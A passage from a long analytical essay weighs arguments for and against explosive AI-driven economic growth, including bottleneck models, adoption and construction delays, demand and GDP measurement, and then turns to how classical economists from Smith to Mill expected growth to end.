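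They then simulated the future with the research feedback described earlier, but with new ideas also speeding up automation. They ran one simulation with machines improving as they have across American business, and another with the whole economy behaving like the computer industry.

| | Like American business since 1950 | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly improvement beyond people's | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
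| Share of remaining tasks automated per year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Income per person in 2060 | 13% above the old trend | infinite, unless people must always do some tasks |

Infinite income is a sign that the model has gone beyond its useful range, as with the models discussed earlier. But for income to become infinite by 2060, growth has to rise from about 10 percent in 2040 to more than 20 percent before then. Jones and Tonetti call this explosion "notably slow", and it is slower than some forecasts from the AI industry. Still, a simulation with strong bottlenecks produces explosive growth within about 35 years. Jones and Tonetti regard the two runs as extremes and expect something between them.

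Even the slow run implies long-run growth of 19 percent a year, though the economy approaches that rate so slowly that almost nothing is visible this century. Whether growth explodes depends on a number they call Φ, which measures how strongly extra output feeds back into further growth. If Φ is above 1, growth accelerates without limit, and if it is below 1, growth eventually settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. The slow run sets n at 1 percent and Φ at 0.95, just short of explosive. With Φ at 0.90, long-run growth would be 9 percent, and at 1 it would have no ceiling. Nobody can measure the inputs to Φ precisely enough to distinguish these cases, so the slow run is better evidence about the next few decades than about where growth ends up.

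Jones and Tonetti's dates have changed a good deal between drafts. The 4 percent gain by 2040 mentioned earlier comes from their January 2026 draft, which projected output 19 percent above trend by 2060. Balsinde (2026), summarizing their February talk in *Past Automation and Future AI*, reports that they put infinite income about two centuries away even with full automation. The March draft made the historical path slightly slower and added the computer industry run, which brought the earliest explosion forward by more than a century. By July, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), the fastest scenario reached 13 percent growth by 2040. The bottlenecks were in every version, and most of the difference comes from how fast Jones and Tonetti assumed machines would improve.

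### Tasks that people always do

Some tasks may never be automated. Jones and Tonetti's examples are helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and playing professional sports. If any such tasks are essential, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.

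This limits how long explosive growth can last, but it doesn't rule it out. Suppose people keep 5 percent of tasks forever and s is 0.3. Output rises 3.6-fold if workers stay where they are and about 72-fold if they all move to the remaining tasks. A 72-fold increase could come from more than 23 years of growth at 20 percent or a century of growth at about 4.4 percent. A few permanent human jobs are therefore compatible with either explosive growth or much slower growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Chad Jones (2026) writes that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over "the vast majority" of the weak links. He gives the example of inverting a matrix, which a computer can do very quickly, though a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

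### Does the past show how AI will behave?

The most common reply to the bottleneck argument is that its estimates come from earlier kinds of automation, which are a poor guide to AI. In response to the January draft, Coey notes that very little in the model is specific to AI. Its parameters describe several decades in which machines took over narrow tasks one at a time. Coey doubts that the parameters governing research would stay the same if AI helped scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments.

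The same doubt applies to the elasticity. Economists estimate it from ordinary changes in prices and wages, and the formula then extrapolates to tasks that cost nothing, a situation no economy has ever been in. People might find more new uses for nearly free expert advice than they did for cheap corn. But the lack of precedent doesn't show which way the estimate is wrong. Computing is the closest thing to a test. Its price has fallen by a factor of millions, yet its share of income has still gone down since 2000, as an elasticity below 1 predicts. This is the sceptics' only good case, but optimists have no example of a good that became almost free and came to dominate the economy.

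Coey also objects that the model treats each task as done by either people or machines, when AI often works alongside someone. A nurse with an excellent diagnostic system may get better at nursing much faster than the 0.5 percent a year the model assumes. This criticism is useful because how fast people improve at bottleneck tasks sets the minimum growth rate, and Jones and Tonetti say they chose their figure by introspection. But people would have to keep improving by 20 percent a year for this alone to make growth explosive. Coey's proposal to add a separate stock of "digital workers" probably changes less than it seems to, because the model already lets machines replace people outright wherever machines are cheaper and lets firms buy more of them.

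### Can machines remove the bottleneck?

Davidson answered Benjamin Jones differently, arguing that once AI has made some services abundant, a growing population of AI systems could turn to whatever people still value. They might design robots for construction work or find ways to extend life radically. Coey similarly argues that real firms would have an incentive to aim their research at the bottlenecks, because it would be more profitable there, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model a new idea improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern.

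The Baumol effect creates an incentive to automate the remaining tasks, because it moves spending towards whatever machines can't yet do. But that incentive has existed for a long time, and Jones's 2021 list still included travel across town and the repair of broken limbs. High prices increase the reward for solving a problem, but they don't make it solvable. Davidson's reply works only if AI systems are better than human engineers at finding solutions, as well as more numerous.

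*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) supports him in theory. In its model, machines' productivity depends on data, and the economy ends up fully automated even when tasks are complements. Machines improve at the next task to be automated about as quickly as at the tasks they already do, so the spread of automation outweighs the Baumol effect. However, this result holds only in the limit, and the model gives no date for full automation.

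Physical work could hold growth back for a long time. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) builds on a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which computers eventually do all the work that would otherwise limit growth. It adds Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement, which people find easy, are often very hard for machines. In Bara's example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as an hour of mental work, and machines take over mental work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92.

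The 80-year gap is weaker support for the sceptics than it looks, because it comes almost entirely from Bara's assumption that the world's computing capacity grows about 22 percent a year. If capacity tripled every year instead, the pace that Amodei thinks the industry can't sustain, machines would take over physical work in about 17 years. Ten million is a rough guess, and better robot software could reduce it. The example shows that physical work could delay full automation for decades, but gives little reason to expect this.

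Research has bottlenecks too. Benjamin Jones pointed out that theories need evidence, and that if testing an AI system's ideas required a bigger Large Hadron Collider, everybody would wait a long time for the result. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) looks for a similar limit within the AI industry, using data on four leading companies from 2014 to 2024. The answer depends heavily on how the model represents research. In the version that allows for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced systems, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers is close to zero, so a million extra automated researchers would achieve very little without more chips.

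Tadepalli shows how the elasticity affects the feedback loop in AI research, using a model in which AI must become more capable as well as cheaper to run. AI's capabilities must improve fast enough to clear a threshold proportional to 1 − s, where s is the elasticity. This threshold is about twice as high at an elasticity of 0.3 as at 2/3. Strong bottlenecks therefore raise the threshold but don't make it impossible to clear.

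### How fast the remaining tasks would have to go

A newer model by Davidson and colleagues reaches a compatible result for the whole economy. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), growth in the model can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks fast enough.

In Jones and Tonetti's own framework, with s = 0.3, the rule x/(1 − s) implies that 20 percent growth needs machines to take over about 14 percent of the remaining human tasks every year. The rate in American business has been about 1.7 percent since 1950, and the computer industry run starts at 4 percent. Automation would therefore have to proceed about eight times as fast as in the past, or more than three times as fast as at the start of that run. After 15 years at 14 percent, people would be doing about a tenth of the tasks they do now. The calculation generously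 assumes that displaced workers find useful work in the remaining tasks and that firms can build all the machines they need, but it doesn't require machines to do everything.

This makes the first premise of the argument for explosive growth the decisive one, and it has to come true soon enough. Someone who expects machines to take over 90 percent of human work within 15 years can accept the Baumol effect, an elasticity of 0.3 and most of Jones and Tonetti's model, and still forecast growth above 20 percent. But anyone who expects the same change to take a century can't forecast growth that fast, even with a much higher elasticity. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, and attributes the disagreement with Chad Jones largely to the timing of automation.

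Recent progress in AI is evidence of fast automation mainly for work done on computers. Programming is the clearest case, but software is only about 2 percent of GDP. Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2 percent if the elasticity of substitution is 1/2, and by less if it is 0.3. Growth of 20 percent would require equally fast automation in hospitals, building sites and kitchens, where there is much less evidence for it.

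Some bottlenecks aren't human tasks. Benjamin Jones gave the example of self-driving cars. They would free everyone who now drives for a living, but passengers would get across town no sooner, and more cars might add to the traffic. Faster travel would take a new kind of vehicle, which people or machines would have to invent and then build in large numbers.

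## Adoption, construction time, leisure and what GDP records

Even if machines could do every task, somebody would have to build the faster vehicles, get permission to run them, and find passengers who wanted to go somewhere. Steps like these are at the centre of the case that Moll and Imas make against double-digit growth. They list five assumptions that, in their view, must all hold:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
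2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
3. Somebody can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

The assumption of continued spending on automated goods raises the bottleneck argument again. The assumption about research is stricter than the theory requires. In the models that Trammell and Korinek reviewed, automating production is enough to raise growth dramatically, and Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches 15 percent growth with almost no contribution from faster research. A list like this can also make a forecast look less likely than it is if readers treat the assumptions as independent. Five independent assumptions, each with an 80 percent chance of holding, would all hold only about a third of the time. These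 assumptions are related, because AI good enough to automate the whole economy quickly could very probably automate research as well.

Moll and Imas limit their claim to the next 10 to 15 years and decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. They expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags", Milton Friedman's phrase about monetary policy. They also point out that growth has to climb from 2 percent, so faster growth later must make up for the slow early years. To become ten times larger in 15 years, an economy must grow by an average of 16.6 percent a year. If it grows only 2 percent a year for the first five years, it must average about 25 percent for the next ten.

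According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll has bet $40,000 that growth will stay below 15 percent through 2033. He would win if firms took ten years to adopt AI, but that delay would hardly affect Davidson's forecast, which covers the whole century. An obstacle would disprove that forecast only if it kept the growth rate down for decades or stopped output from rising after a modest gain.

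### How long firms take to use a new technology

Power stations began selling electricity in London and New York in the early 1880s. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half. The economic historian Paul David drew attention to this delay in 1990 and attributed it to factory design. A steam-powered mill had one large engine that turned long shafts and belts, and the machines stood wherever the shafts ran. Replacing the engine with a large electric motor saved little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and arranged the building around the flow of work, which often meant waiting until the old building wore out.

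Computers followed a similar course. Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, which economists call the Solow paradox. American productivity growth did pick up after 1995, about four decades after businesses bought their first computers. The Bennett School's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) credits the spread of broadband with adding about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s. Few American homes had broadband by 2000, so computers and office networks probably contributed more, but either way the gain was small compared with the growth rates in this debate. People now apply the paradox to AI. Above the Law's *Before We Predict The End Of Lawyers, Let's Take A Deep Breath* (2026) repeats a report in Fortune that AI is slowing productivity growth.

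*Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, published in The Gradient, points out that none of these technologies lifted the long-run growth trend in output per person at the frontier above 3 percent a year. The standard explanation, given by the blog survival8 (2026), is that ideas within any one technology run out, so electricity may have kept growth at 2 percent when it would otherwise have fallen.

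InvestorDaily's *Experts question impact of AI on productivity amid global growth concerns* cites a 2002 paper by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts for the principle that a technology with many uses may at first do little for growth, or even reduce it. One cause of delay is the time it takes to replace old equipment, since a year's investment is only a small fraction of all the equipment an economy owns. The economy in the earlier example invests 25 percent of its output, has capital worth three years of output, and loses 5 percent of that capital a year. Even if every new machine were designed for AI, half of the capital would still be of the old kind after about eight years. If the capital stock were already growing 20 percent a year, the same turnover would take only three years. Old equipment therefore makes explosive growth hard to start, but matters much less once growth is under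 way.

Companies have tried AI far sooner than factories tried electric motors. In a survey quoted in McKinsey's *Growth favors the bold*, nearly 90 percent of companies regularly use AI in at least one part of the business, but only 37 percent of respondents credit it with any effect on profits. When the Kent Clark Center polled its economists, it noted that most companies were still experimenting or running pilots and about a third had begun to use AI on a larger scale. Figures like these go out of date within months. They are also weak evidence about how quickly companies would adopt AI that could do every task, because they describe less capable AI.

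The usual reply is that AI may speed up its own adoption. Much of the delay in adopting electricity came from work people had to do, such as redesigning buildings, retraining staff and finding out what motors were good for. An AI system able to do every task could rewrite a company's software, reorganize its records, and either train its staff or do their jobs. New companies could start without old procedures and take customers from slower rivals. This seems right for office work, where little has to change physically, but less convincing for a hospital or a steelworks.

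Slow adoption could either delay explosive growth or prevent it, depending on whether AI raises output once or keeps raising it. A one-time tenfold gain in output would be explosive if it came within ten years. Spread over 40 years, roughly the time electricity took to transform factories, it would mean growth of only 6 percent a year, which would never be explosive. If machines instead keep building more machines and improving technology, the gains continue while firms are adopting, so slow adoption only delays explosive growth. Economists who cite electricity usually have a one-time gain in mind, while forecasters of explosive growth nearly always mean a continuing one.

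### Building and experimenting

Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, urges people to think harder about what it takes to build a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical swarm of structures that would capture most of a star's energy. Even the two newest reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia each took about ten years from first concrete to commercial operation. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, needed more than three years to bring its first Arizona factory into production. Data centres can be built much faster. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI set up one of the world's largest in about four months, inside an existing factory in Memphis.

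Construction time differs from slow adoption because it affects every round of reinvestment. In the earlier formula for a fully automated economy, growth was s × A − δ, where s is the share of output invested, A is what a dollar's worth of machines produces in a year, and δ is the share of machines that wears out. If machines start work d years after the economy pays for them, this year's new machines come from the smaller investment of d years ago:

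growth = s × A / (1 + growth)^d − δ

The table solves this for an economy that invests 35 percent of its output and loses 5 percent of its machines a year.

| Construction delay | Machines produce their own cost in a year (A = 1) | Machines produce their own cost in six months (A = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 65% |
| 1 year | 23% | 44% |
| 3 years | 17% | 28% |
| 5 years | 14% | 21% |
| 10 years | 9% | 14% |

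In the test described earlier, a construction delay of a few years slowed growth only slightly, but in this simpler model a three-year delay cuts growth from 30 percent to 17 percent. An average delay of five years would keep growth below 20 percent unless machines produced output worth their own cost in little more than six months. Construction time is therefore one of the few objections that could rule out explosive growth for as long as the delays last, even with full automation and no shortage of demand.

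How long it would apply is less clear. Redesign, faulty work and the bankruptcy of the reactor's designer took up much of the decade at Vogtle, whereas China usually builds a reactor in five or six years. AI that could do every task ought to reduce such failures of planning and skill, and robots could work through the night. But concrete still has to set, heavy parts have to be transported, and a factory can't start until the last essential machine arrives. The average delay matters most, and people trying to grow an economy fast would favour things they could build quickly, such as solar panels over reactors.

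Experiments take time too. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in about two days in January 2020, once Chinese scientists had published the virus's genome. Trials and authorization took another 11 months. Faster thinking would have saved two days at most. But 11 months was far less than vaccines usually take, because governments paid for factories in advance and regulators reviewed results as they arrived.

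Waiting also delays results more than it reduces their number. A thousand laboratories can run a thousand five-year trials at once and have all the results after five years. The delay becomes serious when each experiment depends on the one before, since three five-year trials in a row take 15 years however many researchers there are. Medicine could therefore advance slowly while other fields advanced quickly. Growth from building more copies of existing machines doesn't have to wait for experiments, so slow research on its own would only postpone or dampen explosive growth.

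### Resistance, lost customers and attacks

About 45,000 American dockworkers went on strike in October 2024, partly over automation, and the contract that followed limits the automation of their ports until 2030. Business owners also resist change. Car dealers have persuaded many states to stop manufacturers from selling directly to buyers, which protects the dealers at their customers' expense.

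AI would give many more people a reason to resist. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues calculate that workers' share of American income falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030, and that nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Growth in that scenario is 15 percent, so explosive growth might cause even more upheaval. Most voters live mainly on wages, and they could demand laws that keep people in their jobs.

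Governments could use some of the gains to win workers' support. In that scenario, nearly all the extra income goes to people who own capital, so there would be plenty to share. But governments might not share it, and voters who doubted a promise to do so would have good reason to block the machines first.

Resistance in most countries might not prevent explosive growth, though, because a single permissive region could outgrow the rest. Suppose a region that produces 5 percent of world output grows 30 percent a year while everyone else grows 3 percent. World growth starts at a little over 4 percent. After about 13 years the region produces half of world output, and after 15 years the world economy is growing more than 20 percent a year. If the region starts with only 1 percent of world output, world growth takes 22 years to pass 20 percent.

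Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, gave a milder version of this warning on the podcast Epoch After Hours. He said Europe's data protection law had been bad for its businesses, and that a place that tries to control a technology risks ending up without it.

The arithmetic may be too favorable to the region, which would need chips, minerals and machinery that it couldn't make at first and that other countries could refuse to sell. Countries have jointly held back technologies before, including human cloning, but none of those technologies offered a country that broke the agreement the chance to become the world's largest economy. Political resistance could easily delay explosive growth by a decade or two, but preventing it would require nearly every country capable of such growth to resist indefinitely.

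Moll and Imas also argue that AI is different from adding a million workers to the economy. One difference is that workers spend their pay. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas asks whether displaced workers could cut their spending so much that output shrinks, and concludes that the necessary conditions are too extreme to expect. Under milder conditions, weak demand could push growth towards the low end of current forecasts, but governments have tools to counteract it. Imas and Trammell also discussed on Patel's podcast why a collapse in demand is unlikely. Machine owners can keep demand up without a mass market if they spend their income on more machines, as the argument for explosive growth assumes they will. But they would need to expect that somebody would eventually want what the machines produce.

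Cyberattacks would have to be both large and frequent to prevent explosive growth. An economy growing 20 percent a year would take about seven months to recover from an attack that wiped out a tenth of its output. If attacks destroyed a tenth of the capital stock every year, they would act like extra depreciation and cut growth from 30 percent to 20. Fear of attacks might do more harm if it made firms reluctant to let AI systems run anything important.

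### Whether people would want the extra output

The Bennett School observes that most economic studies of AI are about how far it can raise productivity, and few are about what the higher productivity would be for. The second reviewer of Davidson's report pressed this last question harder than anyone, and it was the main reason the reviewer put the probability of explosive growth in output at about 0 percent.

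Output can stay flat while productivity rises rapidly if people supply fewer inputs, such as labor. The reviewer imagined productivity growing 30 percent a year, with a third of the gain going to wages, so that pay rose 10 percent a year and doubled about every seven years. Someone who started work at 21 would earn about four times as much by 35, and could then retire, work 15 hours a week, or alternate years of work with years of travel. People have generally taken some of their growing wealth as leisure, and much faster growth might lead them to take far more.

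But leisure can't offset growth that fast for long. With labour's share at 60 percent and the amount of capital fixed, hours would have to fall 35 percent a year to cancel out 30 percent productivity growth. A 40-hour week would shrink to less than five hours within five years, leaving little work to give up. Historically, people also seem to have cut their hours much more slowly. In 1930, John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour week within a century, and full-time workers in rich countries still work more than twice that.

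Davidson's more basic reply was that if machines do all the work, people can stop working without any loss of output. The reviewer accepted this in principle but argued that people might stop adding machines because they had no use for more, asking, "How many robot servants can one family use?" This objection is better because it applies even under full automation. In the earlier formula, people who already had enough would invest a smaller share of output, and growth would fall.

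The reviewer supported the argument with the example of Jeff Bezos, who doesn't own 60,000 times as many refrigerators as an ordinary person and probably buys things that take a lot of labour, such as hand-spun suits. The reviewer imagined 99 ordinary people, who each consume one unit of goods that takes one unit of inputs to make, and one Bezos, who consumes 10,000 units that take two units of inputs each. If everyone came to live like Bezos, productivity would fall slightly, from 0.502 to 0.5, but total output would rise about 99-fold, from 10,099 units to a million. In this example, richer tastes hold down productivity but don't prevent a huge increase in output, as long as the economy can supply the inputs.

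People also want some things without any obvious limit. The reviewer agreed that this was true of health, and that an economy might build vast numbers of robots and AI systems to look for ways to extend life. Military competition could have the same effect, because a country's security depends on how its defences compare with its rivals'. Trammell told Epoch AI that new goods can reverse the usual link between wealth and people's willingness to give up consumption for safety, and they might similarly weaken the link between wealth and leisure.

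Most of the world is far from having enough. Davidson had pointed out to the reviewer the gap between average income worldwide and in the United States. Closing it would take about ten years of growth at 20 percent, with no one in the United States consuming more than they do now. But people in poor countries would need some way to pay for the goods, and wages wouldn't provide it if machines did all the work. If they had another source of income, satiation would only limit how long explosive growth lasted.

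### Growth that GDP would miss

GDP might not show an explosion in output even if one took place. In his review of Davidson's report, Korinek described two islands that trade with each other. Humans live on one and sell basic goods such as oil, while AIs live on the other, where technology doubles every year, and sell services to the humans. The humans are amazed by these services but spend only a small part of their income on them, and they pay more for energy every year because the AIs want it too. Output rises modestly by the humans' measure but nearly doubles every year by the AIs' measure. Korinek thought this could continue indefinitely.

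Suppose the humans spend 5 percent of their income on AI services, and the quantity they get doubles in a year. This adds about five percentage points to the growth of their consumption. If they also spend 10 percent on energy and have to cut their use by a tenth, they lose one point, which leaves growth of about 4 percent beside an economy growing 100 percent. (In strict national accounts, services bought from another island are imports and don't count towards GDP at all, so Korinek's "human GDP" is closer to a measure of what humans consume.)

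In practice, AI systems would not be isolated on an island, and much of what they use would pass through human accounts. Statisticians treat the electricity and maintenance that an AI company buys as intermediate goods, like the flour in a loaf of bread, and leave them out of GDP. But they count new server farms as investment, as Korinek noted, and would do the same for new chip factories and robots. Suppose this investment starts at 2 percent of GDP and doubles in volume every year, while its prices and the rest of the economy stay the same. It would add two percentage points to GDP growth in the first year, and by the fifth year GDP would be growing about 25 percent a year.

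Korinek's scenario can therefore last only if the machines get cheaper about as fast as they multiply. If their price halved every year, spending on them would stay at about 2 percent of GDP, and they would keep adding only about two percentage points to growth. Computing has behaved somewhat like this, since its share of income has fallen as its power has grown. The same pattern is harder to imagine for robots and power stations, which take a lot of metal. The two islands are a good description of an AI economy only if it is mostly software and does not build on a large scale in the physical world.

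GDP also usually misses the benefit of a new good's arrival. Statisticians measure inflation by comparing the price of the same good at two dates, but a new good has no earlier price, so they usually add it to the index after it goes on sale. If a cure for a cancer sells for $10,000 and patients would have paid $200,000, GDP records only the $10,000. GDP may even fall if the cure replaces years of more expensive treatment.

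AI itself is also hard to measure in the national accounts. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) says that companies often record the cost of training models and preparing data as a running expense, although the models and data last for years, like other investments. GDP can overstate AI's contribution at first, because it includes huge outlays on data centres, and understate how much AI later helps the rest of the economy.

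Some of AI's work might also produce nothing that GDP should count. Gulf Times' *AI will not supercharge GDP growth* argues that much economic activity consists of people competing for advantage over one another. If lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to examine every possible precedent, neither side gains. But even if a fifth of the economy worked like this and never grew, 30 percent growth in the rest would still mean 24 percent growth overall.

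Errors in price indexes would have to be far larger than past estimates to conceal explosive growth. In 1996, a commission under the economist Michael Boskin estimated that the American consumer price index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year, a little over half of it because of new products and better quality. For 20 percent growth to be recorded as 5 percent, statisticians would have to miss about 15 points a year, and after 15 years they would be underestimating output by a factor of seven. Rapid invention would make the error larger than in 1996, but probably not that large. Measurement problems could plausibly make 20 percent growth appear to be 15 percent, which would matter for bets and thresholds, but the growth would still be obviously extraordinary.

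### Why people in the AI industry expect more

Moll and Imas think that people in the industry expect too much from AI mainly because they generalize from their surroundings. Somebody who watches AI take over programming may assume that dentistry and road building will soon follow. Moll and Imas also suggest that some insiders may believe what suits them, or trust growth theory too much because its mathematics is elegant.

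Generalizing from software is a real risk, but that explanation doesn't fit some AI insiders. Amodei, who runs an AI company, worries that fast growth might be confined to the area around Silicon Valley. The AI experts in Karger and colleagues' survey, about half of them from AI companies, gave a median growth forecast under rapid AI progress that was only slightly above Moll and Imas's baseline. Double-digit forecasts may be common among insiders who publish forecasts, but they don't seem typical of the industry.

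Self-interest is also a poor predictor of economists' views, because some leading sceptics now work in the industry. Imas is a professor at Chicago and director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind. Chad Jones, whose models supply much of the bottleneck argument, took leave from Stanford to become an Anthropic employee at the end of June 2026, according to a note with the Chinese translation of his *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. He had finished the paper before the company approached him.

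Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two camps differ less in what they believe about AI than in the beliefs they start from, and notes that they stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground. This fits the objections about adoption and construction, where the same facts support either side. An economist who starts from 150 years of steady 2 percent growth sees the decades electricity took to spread as the normal pace of change, while a forecaster who starts from the longer record, in which growth itself has sped up, sees a pace that one more change in technology could speed up.

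## What economists expected during the industrial revolution

The most recent such change was the industrial revolution, the move from farming and handicrafts to machine industry that began in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century. The founders of economics lived through its early decades and expected growth to end in a stationary state, in which capital, population and output would stop rising. They gave different reasons for expecting this, and none of them set a date.

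### Smith and Malthus

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith divided countries into progressive, stationary and declining ones. North America was progressive and Bengal was declining. China had long been one of the richest countries in the world, but travellers still described it in almost the same terms as Marco Polo had five centuries earlier. Smith thought it had perhaps acquired its "full complement of riches", meaning all that its laws and institutions allowed. He argued that better laws would let a country grow richer, but that its soil, climate and position would still limit its wealth.

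Smith used interest rates to judge how close a country was to that ceiling. He argued in the chapter *Of the Profits of Stock* that as capital accumulates, its owners compete for the same opportunities and profits fall, so borrowers won't pay as much interest. The Dutch government could borrow at 2 percent and the English government at 3. Holland was richer per person than England, and Smith thought it was approaching its limit while England still had further to grow.

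Adam Smith took population growth as the best sign of prosperity, and repeated the accepted view that the populations of Britain and most of Europe would not double in less than 500 years. In the American colonies, the population doubled in 20 or 25. *Of the Different Progress of Opulence in Different Nations*, a part of *The Wealth of Nations*, uses this comparison to argue that countries grow slowly when their wealth depends on commerce and manufactures, and quickly when it depends on farming. Doubling in 500 years means growing 0.14 percent a year. According to the historian E. A. Wrigley's *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* (2003), the English population was growing about 1.7 percent a year by the early nineteenth century, twelve times as fast.

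Thomas Malthus wrote *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) in reply to William Godwin and the Marquis de Condorcet, who had argued that reason and science could improve human life without any fixed limit. Malthus argued that unchecked population grows geometrically, while food grows only arithmetically. He supposed that Britain had seven million people, doubling every 25 years, and generously allowed food production to rise over each such period by an amount equal to its initial level. After a century there would be 112 million people and food for 35 million. Hunger, disease and late marriage would keep the population from outgrowing its food supply, but most people would remain poor because any gain in living standards would lead to more births.

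The English population nearly doubled in the next half century. Output per person rose as well, which Malthus's theory did not allow for long.

### Ricardo's farm

The most careful argument came from David Ricardo, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). He uses the example of a farmer who employs ten men on the best land. They grow 180 quarters of wheat a year (a quarter was eight bushels, a little over 200 kilograms), which sell at £4 each, or £720 in all. Each man earns £24 and spends £12 on three quarters of wheat and £12 on everything else. After paying £240 in wages, the farmer has £480 left, a profit of 16 percent on a capital of £3,000.

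Now the population grows and needs more food. Farmers turn to poorer land, where the next ten men grow only 170 quarters. Nobody will farm this land unless the smaller harvest also sells for £720, so the price of wheat rises to £4.24 a quarter. Wages then rise so that workers can still afford to eat, and the farmer keeps less of the £720.

The farmer on the best land gains nothing from the higher price. Other farmers would pay ten quarters a year to move there from the poorer land, so the landlord can charge that much in rent. Manufacturers also have to pay the higher wages, but their goods take no more labour to make than before and sell at the old price, so profits fall in manufacturing as well as farming.

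| Harvest of the last ten men (quarters) | Price of a quarter | Wages of ten men | Profit | Profit on £3,000 | Rent on the best land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | £4.00 | £240 | £480 | 16% | £0 |
| 170 | £4.24 | £247 | £473 | 15.8% | £42 |
| 160 | £4.50 | £255 | £465 | 15.5% | £90 |
| 150 | £4.80 | £264 | £456 | 15.2% | £144 |
| 140 | £5.14 | £274 | £446 | 14.9% | £206 |
| 90 | £8.00 | £360 | £360 | 12% | £720 |
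| 36 | £20.00 | £720 | £0 | 0% | £2,880 |

Ricardo worked through all of these cases except the 90-quarter one, which applies his rules. In the last row, wages use up the whole £720, and the landlord of the best farm receives four fifths of its harvest. Ricardo expected investment to stop long before that point, because people save and invest only if they expect a decent return. Without new investment, employers would need no more workers and the population would stop growing.

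Ricardo admitted that he had chosen the numbers at random, but that doesn't weaken the argument. A bigger problem is that better methods can make up for worse land. Ricardo himself wrote that improvements in machinery and farming check the fall in profits from time to time. In his example, a method that raised every harvest by 20 percent would bring the last ten men's harvest from 150 quarters back to 180, and profits back to 16 percent. The stationary state arrives only if improvements come too slowly to offset the poorer land. Ricardo believed they would be too slow, and blamed "the laws of nature, which have limited the productive powers of the land". But his arithmetic includes no rate of improvement, so it can't show whether he was right. Land limits growth in his theory as the hardest tasks do in today's bottleneck models.

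Ricardo's theory was at least as much a warning about trade policy as a forecast. He thought a small country that imported its food freely could accumulate a great deal of capital before profits fell much, and he campaigned against the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports. Elsewhere in the book, he wrote that he trusted Britain was still far from the stationary state.

### Mill in the railway age

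In 1848, when Britain already had thousands of miles of railway, John Stuart Mill's *The Principles of Political Economy* still described economic progress as "not in its nature unlimited" and asked where it would end. Mill thought profits in a rich country were always close to the lowest rate at which people would bother to save, so Britain was always on the verge of the stationary state. Only new inventions, cheap imports, investment abroad and the waste of capital in financial crises kept it from getting there. He also extended Ricardo's argument from farms to factories. He reasoned that because manufacturers got their materials from the land, those materials would also eventually take more and more labour to produce.

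Unlike Smith, who called the stationary state "dull", Mill rather looked forward to it. He thought that if people had fewer children, growth could stop at a comfortable standard of living, and inventions could start to shorten the working day, which he doubted they had done so far. He expected technology to keep improving and saw no limit to the growth of human power over nature, but he still thought the economy would stop growing, partly because he hoped people would take the gains as leisure. The second reviewer of Davidson's report made a similar argument about AI.

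Mill had less excuse than Smith or Ricardo, because he had seen two generations of steam power. By the time he wrote, British output per person was growing about 1 percent a year.

### People who expected more

Some contemporaries disagreed with Malthus. In the late 1820s Nassau Senior, Oxford's first professor of political economy, argued that food tends to increase faster than population in a well-governed country. His evidence was that most nations had become better fed as their populations grew.

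The best-known optimist was Thomas Babington Macaulay, a historian and politician. His 1830 essay *Southey's Colloquies on Society* reviewed a book in which the poet Robert Southey blamed manufacturing for making the poor more miserable. Macaulay answered with figures, such as the fall in Manchester's annual death rate from one person in 28 in the middle of the eighteenth century to one in 45 by 1830. He wrote that "many people would think us insane" for predicting that in 1930 the British Isles would have fifty million people, better fed, clothed and housed than the English of his time, and that every house would contain machines of kinds not yet invented.

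About 49 million people lived in the British Isles in 1930, and average income in Britain had roughly tripled since 1830. Macaulay had expected readers to call such a future insane, but it took income growth of only about 1.1 percent a year. He said he was prophesying nothing, and he reasoned entirely from the historical record. He argued that Parliament in 1720 would have found a true description of 1830 just as incredible, and that people in every generation had believed improvement was about to end. This reasoning turned out to be a better guide than Ricardo's theory, but it didn't explain what would keep growth going or how fast it would be.

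Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed early mechanical computers, came closer to an explanation in 1832. He argued that knowledge makes further discoveries easier, an effect Ricardo had left out, so science would give manufacturers ever more power. If the coal ran out, he suggested, they could use the tides and the heat of Iceland's hot springs. In modern terms, he thought that existing knowledge helps researchers more than the loss of the easy ideas hurts them, though Bloom and colleagues' American data suggest the opposite.

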